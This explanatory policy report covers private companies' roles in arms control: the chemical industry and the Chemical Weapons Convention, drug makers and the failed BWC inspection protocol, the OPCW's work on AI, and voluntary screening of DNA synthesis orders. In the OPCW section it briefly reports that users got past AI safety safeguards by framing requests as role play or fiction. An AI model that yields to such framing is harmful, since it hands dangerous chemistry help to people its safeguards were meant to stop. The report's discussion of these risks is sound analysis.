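# Private technology firms in arms control: the record and limits of industry partnerships on AI, cyber tools and biotechnology

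## What does it mean to bring companies into arms control?

Arms control means agreed limits on developing, holding, selling or using weapons. These limits can be legally binding or simply promises. They can abolish a whole class of weapon, cap the number of missiles a country keeps, or restrict only how armies use a weapon. In common usage, the term also includes non-proliferation, which limits how many states have a weapon, and disarmament, which aims to get rid of it.

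For most of its history, arms control was conducted between governments. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines it in terms of agreements that states make. *The Foundations of Arms Control* (Daase and Kuhn, 2025) describes it as cooperation between potential adversaries to make war less likely, to limit its violence, or to lower the cost of preparing for it. Neither definition mentions companies. Yet private firms now develop and sell much of the technology that goes into new weapons, and governments, UN bodies and campaign groups have spent about three decades trying to enlist them in limiting it. These efforts range from opening factories to inspectors to asking software firms to turn away customers.

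### Treaties, voluntary codes and verification

A government usually signs a treaty to announce its intention, then ratifies it later to bind the country in law. Some governments sign but never ratify. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on weapons sales between countries, but did not ratify it, and in 2019 President Trump announced that the country would withdraw. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) treats signing as an easy signal to send, often to an audience abroad. Ratifying is slower and harder because interest groups at home have to accept the agreement.

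A voluntary code is a public promise by a company or a state that no law enforces and that its maker can drop. It is often much weaker than a treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment that put companies' average compliance with their voluntary AI commitments to the White House at 53 percent. But Lamberth and Scharre conclude from past cases that legal force has little effect on whether an agreement succeeds. Armies used poison gas in the First World War in spite of treaty law, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, has had some success in limiting the sale of certain missiles. Lamberth and Scharre attribute states' compliance to reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will answer a violation in kind. Companies may have no equivalent. If one firm breaks a shared code, a competitor may lose customers by continuing to honor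 it, and has little to fear from the first firm for doing the same.

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement do what they agreed to do. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah owned by the American company Hercules. Treaties with many members more often give this job to a permanent body, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. In other cases, states rely on their own satellites and intelligence services.

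Whether a verification scheme can detect cheating depends on its details. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues) examines factors including the number of inspection mechanisms, how much access inspectors get, whether they are independent of the parties, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request. But an inspector with enough access to confirm compliance may also learn where the other side is weak and, in a private plant, may see trade secrets.

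An arms control agreement can provide for inspections without being legally binding. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal made it a political agreement to avoid ratification in the US Senate, but it still gave international inspectors access to Iranian facilities.

### Why private technology changes the problem

The older agreements mostly dealt with things that governments owned and could count. Between 1868 and 1936, European powers signed treaties on weapons including exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and warships. Lamberth and Scharre observe that none of these treaties tried to stop the spread of the underlying chemistry or the internal combustion engine. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, set numerical caps. A government that signed such an agreement could take responsibility for the result because it owned the weapons.

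Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and weapons uses, fits this scheme less well. Almost everything is dual-use to some degree, so the label alone explains little. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) point to two properties that make restraint hard: the military and civilian applications look alike, and the technology is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. Warships lack the first property because they are easy to tell from freighters, but AI has both to a high degree.

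Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of computer chips that can train medical models or cyberweapons. An inspector at a chemical plant can check whether a substance is present, while an inspector at the cluster has to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The comparison is slightly too simple, because some ingredients of nerve agents do have civilian uses, which is why the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extends to private plants. Inspecting software is also difficult because, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, a state could pass an inspection and then update the program after the inspectors leave.

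*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) names four features that make today's dual-use problem especially hard. One is that the private sector has become the main source of innovation, often independent of government control and resistant to it. In AI, industry developed nearly 90 percent of the world's most notable models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's policy brief *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* puts the 2025 share at over 90 percent. These counts show that industry has most of the skill and equipment, though they include notable models whether or not anyone puts them to military use, and they cannot capture secret government work.

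The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a split between authority and capability, in which public bodies set the rules but private organizations make the decisions that shape the risks, largely out of public view. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter summary from the same survey, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose details such as training code and dataset sizes for some of their largest systems. To judge these systems for itself, a government or treaty body would have to hire people with the necessary expertise. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

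Unlike an army, a company can also move to a country with laxer rules, Andersson Sundén and colleagues note. Or it can keep a product out of a strict market, as Meta did when it withheld an AI model from the European Union. It is uncertain how often strict rules have this effect. The researchers tested whether treaties with more demanding verification were less likely to be ratified and found no statistically significant relationship. This makes them less sure that strict rules drive companies abroad, though they allow that such rules might.

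The industry's concentration helps anyone trying to control it, though. Stanford HAI reports that almost all the computing power behind notable AI models comes through a single chip foundry in Taiwan. Gallagher and colleagues think it may be feasible to control physical goods whose supply passes through such a chokepoint, but they expect attempts to deny access to a technology made almost entirely of software to fail.

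### Four roles a company can have

A company can be subject to arms control rules. Soviet inspectors stood at Hercules's gate under a treaty that two governments had negotiated. Under today's export controls, officials decide which goods manufacturers may sell to which buyers, and the companies have to comply.

A company can also operate the controls itself. A firm that makes DNA to order may check each order and customer for signs that someone wants to build a pathogen. AI developers do something similar when they decide who gets access to a model. Shaw and colleagues mention firms that have experimented with more restrictive releases, and cite Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview. Companies in this role do work one might expect of a licensing office, sometimes with no law requiring it.

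A company's more familiar role is as the supplier of a weapon or of a part the weapon depends on. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, provides the Maven Smart System, an AI-driven intelligence platform that the Pentagon uses. On February 28, 2026, a Tomahawk missile, built by another company, destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. Citing an investigation by the *Military Times*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues write in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the likely cause was Maven's processing of out-of-date data, which still listed the school as a military compound. If that account is right, a software supplier can matter as much to where a missile lands as the firm that built it.

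Companies also advise on the rules and campaign over them. In April 2026 more than 100 people from universities, think tanks, governments, US national laboratories and the AI industry met in Pacific Grove, California, to discuss AI in relation to nuclear and biological weapons. The conference secretariat later issued seven principles, including that AI developers must contribute to governing risks before they arrive. Shaw and colleagues, who work at the center that organized the conference, write that several leading AI companies have endorsed the need for it to continue, but do not name them. Companies can also campaign against regulation, as in 2025, when dozens of firms asked the European Union to delay its AI Act.

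One firm may hold several roles at once. Hercules had to accept inspectors as a supplier, because its Utah plant had made rocket motors for missiles. An AI developer can hold more roles than that. It may sell a model to a defense ministry, decide which requests the model will refuse, and advise officials on rules for such models. Governments want these firms' advice because few others know the products as well, but giving it also lets a firm try to fit the rules to what it already sells.

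### How much oversight states accept

Company promises fall short of the ideal of a treaty with inspectors, but so do many agreements between states. The best evidence comes from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, which the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes as an overview of arms control agreements since 1817. During a two-day research event in April 2026, Wan and colleagues sorted its 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. The highest is verified compliance, where an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states say. The next is demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves without verification, followed by consultation, where parties can raise concerns but no binding mechanism follows. The lowest level, with no oversight, held the most agreements, nearly 40 percent of the total, or roughly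 fifty.

The figure is a share of agreements, although a heading in the same article refers to 40 percent of regulated weapons. A pact on one type of missile counts as much as a ban on a whole class of arms, and lapsed agreements count alongside those in force. The database also includes political deals such as the one with Iran. It probably includes unilateral pledges too, since Schwab excluded unilateral agreements when narrowing the collection for a separate analysis in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*. No partner has the right to check a unilateral pledge, so these entries would tend to raise the share of agreements without oversight.

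A separate analysis of the same 128 agreements supports the broad finding. For *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi coded them by different measures, covering who may inspect, who can challenge a finding and who must report, and also found that strong verification was the exception.

Independent verification has also become rarer. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements that included it in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

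A company promise that nobody checks is not unusual by the standards of arms control, but it may be weaker than a treaty without inspectors. Governments can still use satellites and spies to monitor their rivals under such a treaty, while a campaign group has no comparable way to find out what a company does with its customer list.

### Four questions for any partnership

To judge what an industry partnership achieves, one needs to know who took part, what they promised, who checks that they keep their promises, and what happened when doing so cost money.

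Agreements among firms need wide participation because a customer refused by one firm can go to another. Agreements among states have a similar problem. The ban on cluster munitions was signed by 111 states, but not by the United States, Russia or China. An agreement needs more parties as the technology it covers spreads.

It is easier to hold a company to a pledge never to sell a given product than to a pledge to sell responsibly. Lamberth and Scharre find that in wartime states have generally kept to complete bans better than to rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, partly because adversaries can coordinate more easily around a simple rule.

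The four levels of checking that Wan and colleagues use for treaties also fit companies fairly well. An outside body may have access to the firm's records, the firm may publish its own account, it may agree only to talk, or there may be no checking at all.

The hardest test of an arms control commitment is whether it requires giving up something valuable, and states do not have a good record on it. In Lamberth and Scharre's reading of the history, arms control has most often succeeded with weapons that were not especially valuable to the armies giving them up. The same caution applies when a company promises not to sell a product that nobody was going to buy from it. Its promise becomes informative once the company has a contract to lose or a competitor is ready to take the order.

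## Why did chemical makers support their treaty when drug makers resisted theirs?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 lets international inspectors into commercial factories, and the main trade association of American chemical makers helped to negotiate it. Soon afterwards, governments tried to add a similar inspection system to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. American drug and biotechnology firms opposed an important part of that plan, and in 2001 the US government rejected all of it. Neither industry was selling the banned weapons at the time, so a desire to protect weapons sales cannot explain the difference.

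### From making poison gas to refusing orders for it

Some chemical firms opposed an earlier treaty, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. These firms had made such weapons in the First World War, and they lobbied successfully against Senate ratification of the protocol, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a background paper by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

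Companies also helped enlarge the military program during the Cold War. Between 1959 and 1964, Pentagon spending on chemical and biological warfare research rose from $35 million to $158 million a year, after lobbying by the Army Chemical Corps and by an association of officers and executives that chemical companies funded. These figures come from HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, a summary of a 2011 article in *The Nonproliferation Review* by the political scientist Karen Winzoski, who reviewed more than four decades of chemical trade magazines.

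Chemical makers' work for the military during the Vietnam War brought them student hostility and a large legal settlement. Dow, which made napalm, met hostile students when its recruiters visited campuses in the late 1960s. In 1962 the Pentagon had signed contracts with ten manufacturers for defoliants such as Agent Orange. The process for making one of its components also produced a highly toxic dioxin. Studies for the Pentagon could not establish that dioxin had caused veterans' illnesses, but in 1984 seven companies agreed to pay $180 million to veterans and survivors. The companies sued the government to make it share the cost, and lost.

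By the time of the settlement, large firms were turning down weapons work. The Army wanted to replace its aging stockpile with binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous chemicals apart until the shell is in flight, when they mix to form a nerve agent. In December 1981 it invited bids for the chemicals needed to make sarin. The Pentagon also asked large companies whether they would produce a component of VX, another nerve agent, and all those it asked refused. In 1983 the Senate gave the Pentagon $35 million to build its own plant in Arkansas. But the Army still needed commercial ingredients. In January 1990 it ran out of thionyl chloride, which is used to make sarin, and two manufacturers refused its request for 160,000 pounds.

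That May, the administration of President George H. W. Bush offered to stop making binary weapons, and on June 3 Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev completed a bilateral disarmament agreement. The companies' refusals had made the program slower and more embarrassing to continue, but Bush could have continued it. According to HuffPost UK, Winzoski concludes that the refusals left him no other option, which probably overstates their effect. The Army made no attempt to buy the chemical abroad. The Pentagon could also have invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to fill military orders, but Winzoski thinks it held back because the companies would have used a court fight to blame the Army for the weapons.

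Refusing also cost the companies little. The government's most recent offer for the binary program was $124.5 million, and much of that would have gone to state-run plants. The industry had grown from $27.7 billion in 1960 to $295 billion in 1989, so the whole offer was worth about 0.04 percent of a year's business.

### How the treaty applies to private plants

The CWC binds governments, so each member must pass a law that binds the companies on its territory and set up a national authority to collect their reports. The authority sends these reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which employs the inspectors.

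The ban covers any toxic chemical without a legitimate civil use in the quantity produced, including ones not yet invented. Inspectors could not check such a wide category, so the treaty sorts known chemicals into three lists, or schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how much civilian industry depends on them. A further group covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. The Office of Technology Assessment set out the main rules in 1993, with rough estimates of how many American plants each would affect.

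| Group | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers a report | Notice of a routine inspection | Exports to countries outside the treaty | US plants affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard agents | 100 grams | 24 hours | Banned | A few |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint ink that is one step from mustard agent | 1 kilogram to 1 metric ton, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | Banned after three years | 200–300 |
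| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, phosphorus trichloride | 30 metric tons | 120 hours | Only with a certificate of peaceful use | About 1,000 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 metric tons, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 120 hours | No limit | At least 10,000 |

A company above the threshold first declares what it makes. For Schedule 2 chemicals it must also declare what it processes or consumes, so the rule also covers customers such as plastics and electronics firms. Governments had to submit their first declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, and they must file an annual report within 90 days of the end of each year.

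Routine inspections then test whether the declarations are true. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors make an initial visit to assess how much risk the site poses. The OPCW and the government, with the owner closely involved, negotiate an agreement on which areas inspectors may enter, where they may take samples and which records they may read. After that, the plant receives at most two routine inspections a year. Software selects Schedule 3 and other plants at random, with weights that spread inspections fairly among regions. Inspectors examine the equipment, analyze samples and audit the records. Samples can reveal traces of nerve agents in pipes and waste that a visual inspection would miss, although a careful cheat might scrub the line or run a similar pesticide through it.

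Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-country Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request it considers frivolous or abusive. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, though the host government can negotiate over how much the team sees.

The Chemical Weapons Convention protects trade secrets at each stage. Under a procedure called managed access, a plant may cover sensitive equipment or keep inspectors out of an area if it finds another way to answer their concerns. For example, a firm with a secret catalyst could offer samples of the raw material and the finished product but withhold the mixture that contains the catalyst. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) traces managed access and the treaty's confidentiality annex to the concerns of industry, which negotiators regularly consulted.

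The export rules give governments a reason to join. After three years, a country that has not joined can no longer buy Schedule 2 chemicals from member states, and its manufacturers then have trouble getting ingredients for ordinary products.

### What compliance would cost

Companies would have to pay their own inspection costs, and estimates of these varied widely. The company that hosted the first American trial inspection reported spending $10,000, or 100 hours of staff time, on preparation. Industry representatives doubted the figure, since a real inspection would bring in foreign nationals and might follow different procedures. The Department of Defense expected a large site with secret or highly proprietary work to spend between $200,000 and $500,000. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this range might be too high, because it included one-time purchases and probably too many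 staff. For comparison, the industry's trade association put the cost of complying with US environmental rules at about $4.9 billion in 1992.

The burden was heavier for small firms, which had fewer staff to fill in reports and often changed what they made at short notice. Many did not know that the treaty would affect them. In early 1993 the US government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on their new obligations, and only 110 took part. The United States had roughly 20,000 chemical plants, but "industry" support for the CWC mostly meant support from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 members owned more than 90 percent of the country's production capacity.

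### Why the chemical industry changed sides

The association began to support a global ban in 1978, and the Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. American chemical companies no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no income from them to protect. They preferred helping to shape the treaty to having a finished one forced on them. They also expected that supporting a ban would improve their public image and that opposing one would badly damage it.

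Winzoski considers reputation the most important reason, and the order of events fits. The environmental damage from Agent Orange became widely known in 1970, the association endorsed a treaty eight years later, and the large firms turned down the Army after that. In 1984, a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and gave the whole industry another reason to repair its image. But the Army's orders were also too small to be worth much trouble. The firms therefore had two reasons to refuse, and it is hard to tell from trade magazines which one was decisive.

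Fear of losing export markets is a plausible reason for the industry's support in the 1990s, but it cannot explain the original change, because the export penalties mattered only once there was a treaty the United States could be left out of. US chemical exports exceeded imports by about $16 billion in 1992, and American firms would have faced the treaty's restrictions on non-members if the Senate had declined to ratify. The industry could also hope that the treaty would lead Washington to relax its own export controls on trade with other members. The Senate approved the CWC in April 1997, days before it took effect.

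The best explanation for how much work chemical companies put into the treaty is that they wanted a say over its rules. In September 1989 about 400 delegates met in Canberra, including representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry forum that grew out of the conference then met regularly with negotiators in Geneva. Akzo, Alcolac and Monsanto plants hosted trial inspections in 1989 and 1990. Will Carpenter, who chaired the association's working group on the treaty, said industry had managed to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound.

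Companies also used this influence to push for wider inspections. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant in the world that was capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. Most of the plants already producing dual-use chemicals were in Western countries, so a wider system would put more foreign competitors under the same burden. The US government liked the idea at first but then worried about military sites that held these chemicals, and its negotiators narrowed the definition of facilities that would face routine inspection. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower system to spare their young chemical industries. The final treaty covered more plants than had been planned before the proposal, but fewer than the companies had asked for.

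### The biological protocol and its opponents

Unlike the chemical treaty, the BWC had no formal means of monitoring its members, which by early 1998 numbered 140 and included Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya (Tucker 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*). Members had exchanged information since 1987, but mutual suspicion grew. A statement at a U.S. House hearing on the treaty cited the Soviet Union's vast weapons program, which directly violated the BWC and came to light after the country collapsed. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement that would bind its members to inspections. At one stage the draft ran to more than 300 pages, with thousands of passages still in dispute, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress*.

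The plan had three main parts. Governments would declare each year which facilities could serve either weapons or peaceful purposes. They could request a challenge investigation if they had evidence of a violation. Inspectors would also make visits that required no accusation, either to check declared facilities or to clear up questions about a declaration.

The drug companies accepted the first two parts and opposed the third, the visits. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000), a joint paper by members of the industry association PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, sets out both groups' positions. The scientists' group considered the visits essential, while the companies thought they were not valuable enough to justify the risk to their secrets and their sites' reputations. PhRMA had made a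 similar case in a July 1998 position paper, adding that regulatory expenses would affect the price and availability of medicines. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* quotes that position paper in order to criticize it. In a letter that Seachrist reported for the trade publication *BioWorld*, industry groups also argued that routine or random visits were unlikely to catch anyone breaking the treaty.

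Chemical firms had wanted nearly the opposite. They had favored routine inspections because these would make challenge inspections of industry rarer, and a challenge inspection implies that the plant has done something wrong. Drug makers preferred challenge inspections, perhaps because they expected very few of them.

Drug makers also had reason to think they could lose more from a single inspection than chemical makers could. In a 1999 foreign relations law, the US Congress warned that one bacterial strain could account for a large share of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. A chemical company can keep a catalyst out of the sample bottle, but bacteria reproduce, so a few cells on a swab could in principle be enough to copy a strain.

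In February 1994, Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement among the United States, Britain and Russia. The State Department handled the visit badly, which left the drug industry more suspicious of international inspections.

Drug factories, however, already admitted regulators, sometimes from abroad, to check manufacturing standards. A sidebar to the joint paper reports the chemical weapons scholar J. P. Robinson's view that it would be hard to hide a weapons program in a plant regularly inspected in this way. This supports the companies' claim that they posed little risk, but it also makes their fear of further inspections look less reasonable.

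By 2000 the two sides had agreed on much. Klotz and colleagues proposed that American law let site managers, not federal officials, decide what inspectors could see. Companies would also approve any declaration about their own facilities and help set the criteria for judging inspectors. The draft protocol already contained managed access rules almost identical to those of the CWC, which the US chemical industry had helped develop. Challenge investigations under the protocol were expected to need a vote of its executive council to proceed, whereas the CWC's council has to vote to stop one.

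### Who killed the protocol?

On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other governments in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft. He said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger national security and confidential business information. The talks needed consensus, so the refusal ended them.

At a press conference that day, Mahley denied that lobbying by the pharmaceutical industry had decided the matter (transcript in USINFO, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). Mahley said that all the government's agencies had reviewed the text and judged that it would not meet American security aims without unacceptable drawbacks. An official has obvious reasons to say this, and the government's own stated objections included the risk to business secrets. *Verification methods for international AI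 agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) attributes the American rejection to concern about proprietary information.

However, the evidence for a larger government role is stronger. *The effects of American scientific communities and industry*, a 2007 doctoral thesis by Winzoski, concludes that the drug and biotechnology industry played a minor part in the decision. The thesis draws on four decades of scientific and industry publications and on interviews with people involved. The Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency had secret biodefense research that inspectors might have exposed. American negotiators had also objected for years to the rules specifying which biodefense facilities governments must declare, and other delegations weakened the text to meet these objections.

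The government also rejected more than the industry had opposed. Drug companies were willing to accept declarations and challenge investigations. Mahley told reporters that challenge investigations might have some value in themselves but would not work within this protocol. The United States did not offer to sign a version without the disputed visits, which would have been the obvious solution if industry lobbying had been the main obstacle.

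Companies may still have had an indirect effect. They pressed for more managed access and fewer inspections, and each concession made it easier for a violator to hide. The government could then say, with some justification, that the protocol would not catch cheats. It is impossible to tell how much industry contributed to this weakness, because the government also wanted looser inspections to protect its own laboratories.

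### What the comparison can explain

Fear of losing trade secrets does not by itself turn an industry against inspections. The large chemical firms supported the CWC even though, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, this fear was the industry's main concern about inspections.

The US government's position best explains why one agreement survived and the other did not. Washington worried about secret sites in both negotiations. It signed the chemical treaty after getting the inspection rules narrowed, but walked away from the biological protocol even after winning concessions. It may never have thought the chemical system suitable for biology. Dando and Whitby (2025) report that in 2010 Mahley recalled that one American concern had been that many people saw the CWC as a model for the protocol. The political circumstances also differed. Iraq's gas attacks on Iran and the end of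 the Cold War had given the chemical talks a strong push, whereas the administration that rejected the protocol took office in 2001 and had already turned against the Kyoto climate agreement.

Several differences between the two industries would have made chemical firms more cooperative, but with only two industries to compare, there is no way to tell which mattered most. Chemical firms, unlike drug firms, had a bad public image that came partly from war work. A biotechnology company's most valuable secrets were probably easier to carry away than a chemical company's. Chemical companies had hosted several trial inspections without much trouble, while drug companies remembered the Pfizer visit. Chemical exporters also stood to lose sales if their country stayed out of the treaty, and Klotz and colleagues mention no similar penalty when they list the main parts of the biological draft.

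A later project suggests that the drug industry's attitude was not fixed. CSIS, a Washington research institute, recruited more than a dozen senior scientists and managers from drug and biotechnology firms to design trial inspections for monitoring the BWC, and held up the chemical industry as the example to follow. These volunteers were probably friendlier to inspections than their colleagues. The BWC still has no inspectors, and some checks on biotechnology companies, such as screening orders for custom-made DNA, are now voluntary.

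### The chemical inspectors and AI

Heydenrych reports in *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* that the CWC now has 193 members and that the OPCW has verified the destruction of all the stockpiles they declared. This does not include undeclared weapons, and Syria used chemical weapons after it had joined.

In October 2024 the OPCW held a conference on AI in Rabat, Morocco, with the chemical industry as one of its three themes. The main warning was about retrosynthesis software, which works backward from a molecule to the ingredients and steps needed to make it. Openly available versions could let people with little training make chemicals that until now only experts could produce. Inspectors could use the same software to identify unusual ingredients whose sales they should watch.

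A temporary working group of scientists has since taken up the subject. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), it met in The Hague in April 2025 and will advise on questions including the warning signs of misuse, existing safeguards and how AI will change chemical production. Members who specialize in chemical synthesis judged that software had largely solved the problem of planning it, but they did not yet consider remote, automated laboratories a reliable way to carry out the plans. Stanisław Jastrzębski of the Polish company molecule.one, which sells planning software, estimated that 30 to 50 percent of chemical reactions fail. AI has advanced quickly since then, so these judgments may already be out of date.

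Two large technology companies also briefed the group. Teodoro Laino of IBM, whose team has linked language models to laboratory robots, proposed that developers of powerful chemistry models adopt something like the disclosure rules of cybersecurity, where researchers report a flaw privately before they publish it. Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind said the company identifies ways its models could be misused, tests the models against limits it has set, and then adds safeguards. Members of the group gave examples of users who got around such safeguards by framing requests as role play or fiction. Iljazi and others replied that newer models were harder to trick this way but that gaps remained.

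These companies have a much looser relationship with the OPCW than chemical plants do. They came as invited speakers, and the treaty's reporting rules, which are based on kilograms of chemicals, do not cover the software they described. Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's director of verification, said the rules may also fall short at the plants, because new methods of synthesis could allow someone to make a chemical weapon in amounts too small to require a declaration. Her staff have begun to explore choosing inspections by risk and relying less on the schedules, but member states disagree on what counts as risk.

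The inspectors' own use of AI is still limited, partly because of budgets and because much of their data is classified. They also lack some of the data they need. Almost a third of member states have not passed laws requiring their companies to report, which Browne said causes significant underreporting, particularly by countries with sizable chemical industries. Trade records could help fill the gap, but Heydenrych reports that about 70 percent of the import and export data cannot be verified.

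## How well has voluntary screening by DNA suppliers worked?

There are no treaty inspectors, so keeping dangerous genetic material from people who might misuse it depends heavily on the companies that make DNA and RNA to order. The largest suppliers have checked their orders and customers, a practice called synthesis screening, for well over a decade, although no general law requires it. Smaller suppliers have been less consistent, and no outside body regularly tests any supplier. In the best-known trial, 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill a disguised order related to the 1918 influenza virus.

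### How a supplier checks an order

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can submit its sequence of nucleotides, the four chemical letters of DNA, on a supplier's website and receive the molecule by mail. Orders range from short single strands, called oligonucleotides, to whole genes. Laboratories can also buy a benchtop synthesizer and make DNA themselves. The risk that someone could build a dangerous virus from synthetic DNA drew wide attention in 2002, when scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported making infectious poliovirus from sequence data and commercial DNA, without starting from live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American response to that experiment.

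*Screening State of Play* (Kane and Parker, 2024) describes the usual procedure, based on 18 interviews with suppliers and others in the field. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether they belong to an organization with a legitimate use for the DNA. Software compares the order with "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA or RNA associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. If one of these is the closest match, a human expert reviews the order. The supplier then asks the customer what the DNA is for, and whether the laboratory has suitable safety procedures and any export license it needs. Finally, the supplier fills or refuses the order.

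US guidance advises a supplier that still has doubts about an order to contact the nearest FBI coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. Members of the main industry consortium keep their screening records for at least eight years, which could help investigators trace material that got past the check.

Human review is the expensive part of screening, because the software produces many false alarms and an expert has to look into each one. When the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that screening made up a growing share of the cost of oligonucleotides, because synthesis kept getting cheaper and expert staff did not.

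### The suppliers' consortium

Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to screen its orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test software that compared orders with the pathogens and toxins US law already controlled. In 2004 Congress made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used as a smallpox vaccine. This gave other suppliers a reason to take an interest in screening, because they worried that they might unknowingly help someone commit the crime.

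In June 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name and the address of a London house to buy a fragment of smallpox DNA. The fragment was 78 letters long, out of about 185,000 in the full genome, and posed almost no danger, but the story embarrassed the industry. That summer, Blue Heron and six other firms formed a consortium to harmonize their practices and lobby for what they considered sensible regulation. They worked out a procedure with the FBI for reporting suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

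In 2009 the industry chose the more thorough and expensive of two proposed screening standards, although no law required it. A group founded by German suppliers had drafted a code under which human experts would assess worrying matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected list, which would have been faster and cheaper but would have missed more. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and by September the two companies had withdrawn the idea. In November they joined Blue Heron and two other firms in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol kept the human review. Epstein and colleagues think suppliers had probably taken the *Guardian* story as a warning that a scandal could hurt them all.

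The IGSC protocol commits members to screening every gene they sell and every customer, keeping records, and refusing and reporting suspicious orders. Since 2017, members have also promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to laboratories doing legitimate research.

Checks on whether members keep these promises are limited. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (2019) describes an entry test in which a prospective member must run a set of trial sequences through its screening system. But each company keeps the details of its system private, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it is good enough. On the scale that Wan and colleagues apply to treaties, this is much closer to self-reporting by states than to independent verification.

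### Government guidance from 2010 to 2025

HHS issued its first guidance in October 2010, drawing heavily on existing industry practice. It asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to look for sequences from pathogens and toxins that US law already regulated. Nobody had to follow the guidance, not even scientists with federal grants, and some in the industry considered it a lower standard than their own.

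Five years later a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organization, found that suppliers widely complied anyway. It also pointed out that federal grantees and contractors made up a very large part of the American market, so the government could create a strong incentive to screen by requiring them to buy only from suppliers that did. A federal advisory board had recommended this in December 2006, but the government did not adopt the idea until 2024.

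By then, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) had extended the guidance to RNA, to shorter and single-stranded DNA, and to resellers, customers and the makers of benchtop synthesis machines. It also covered harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. That same month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed the White House science office to write a screening framework and federal agencies to make compliance with it a condition of research funding.

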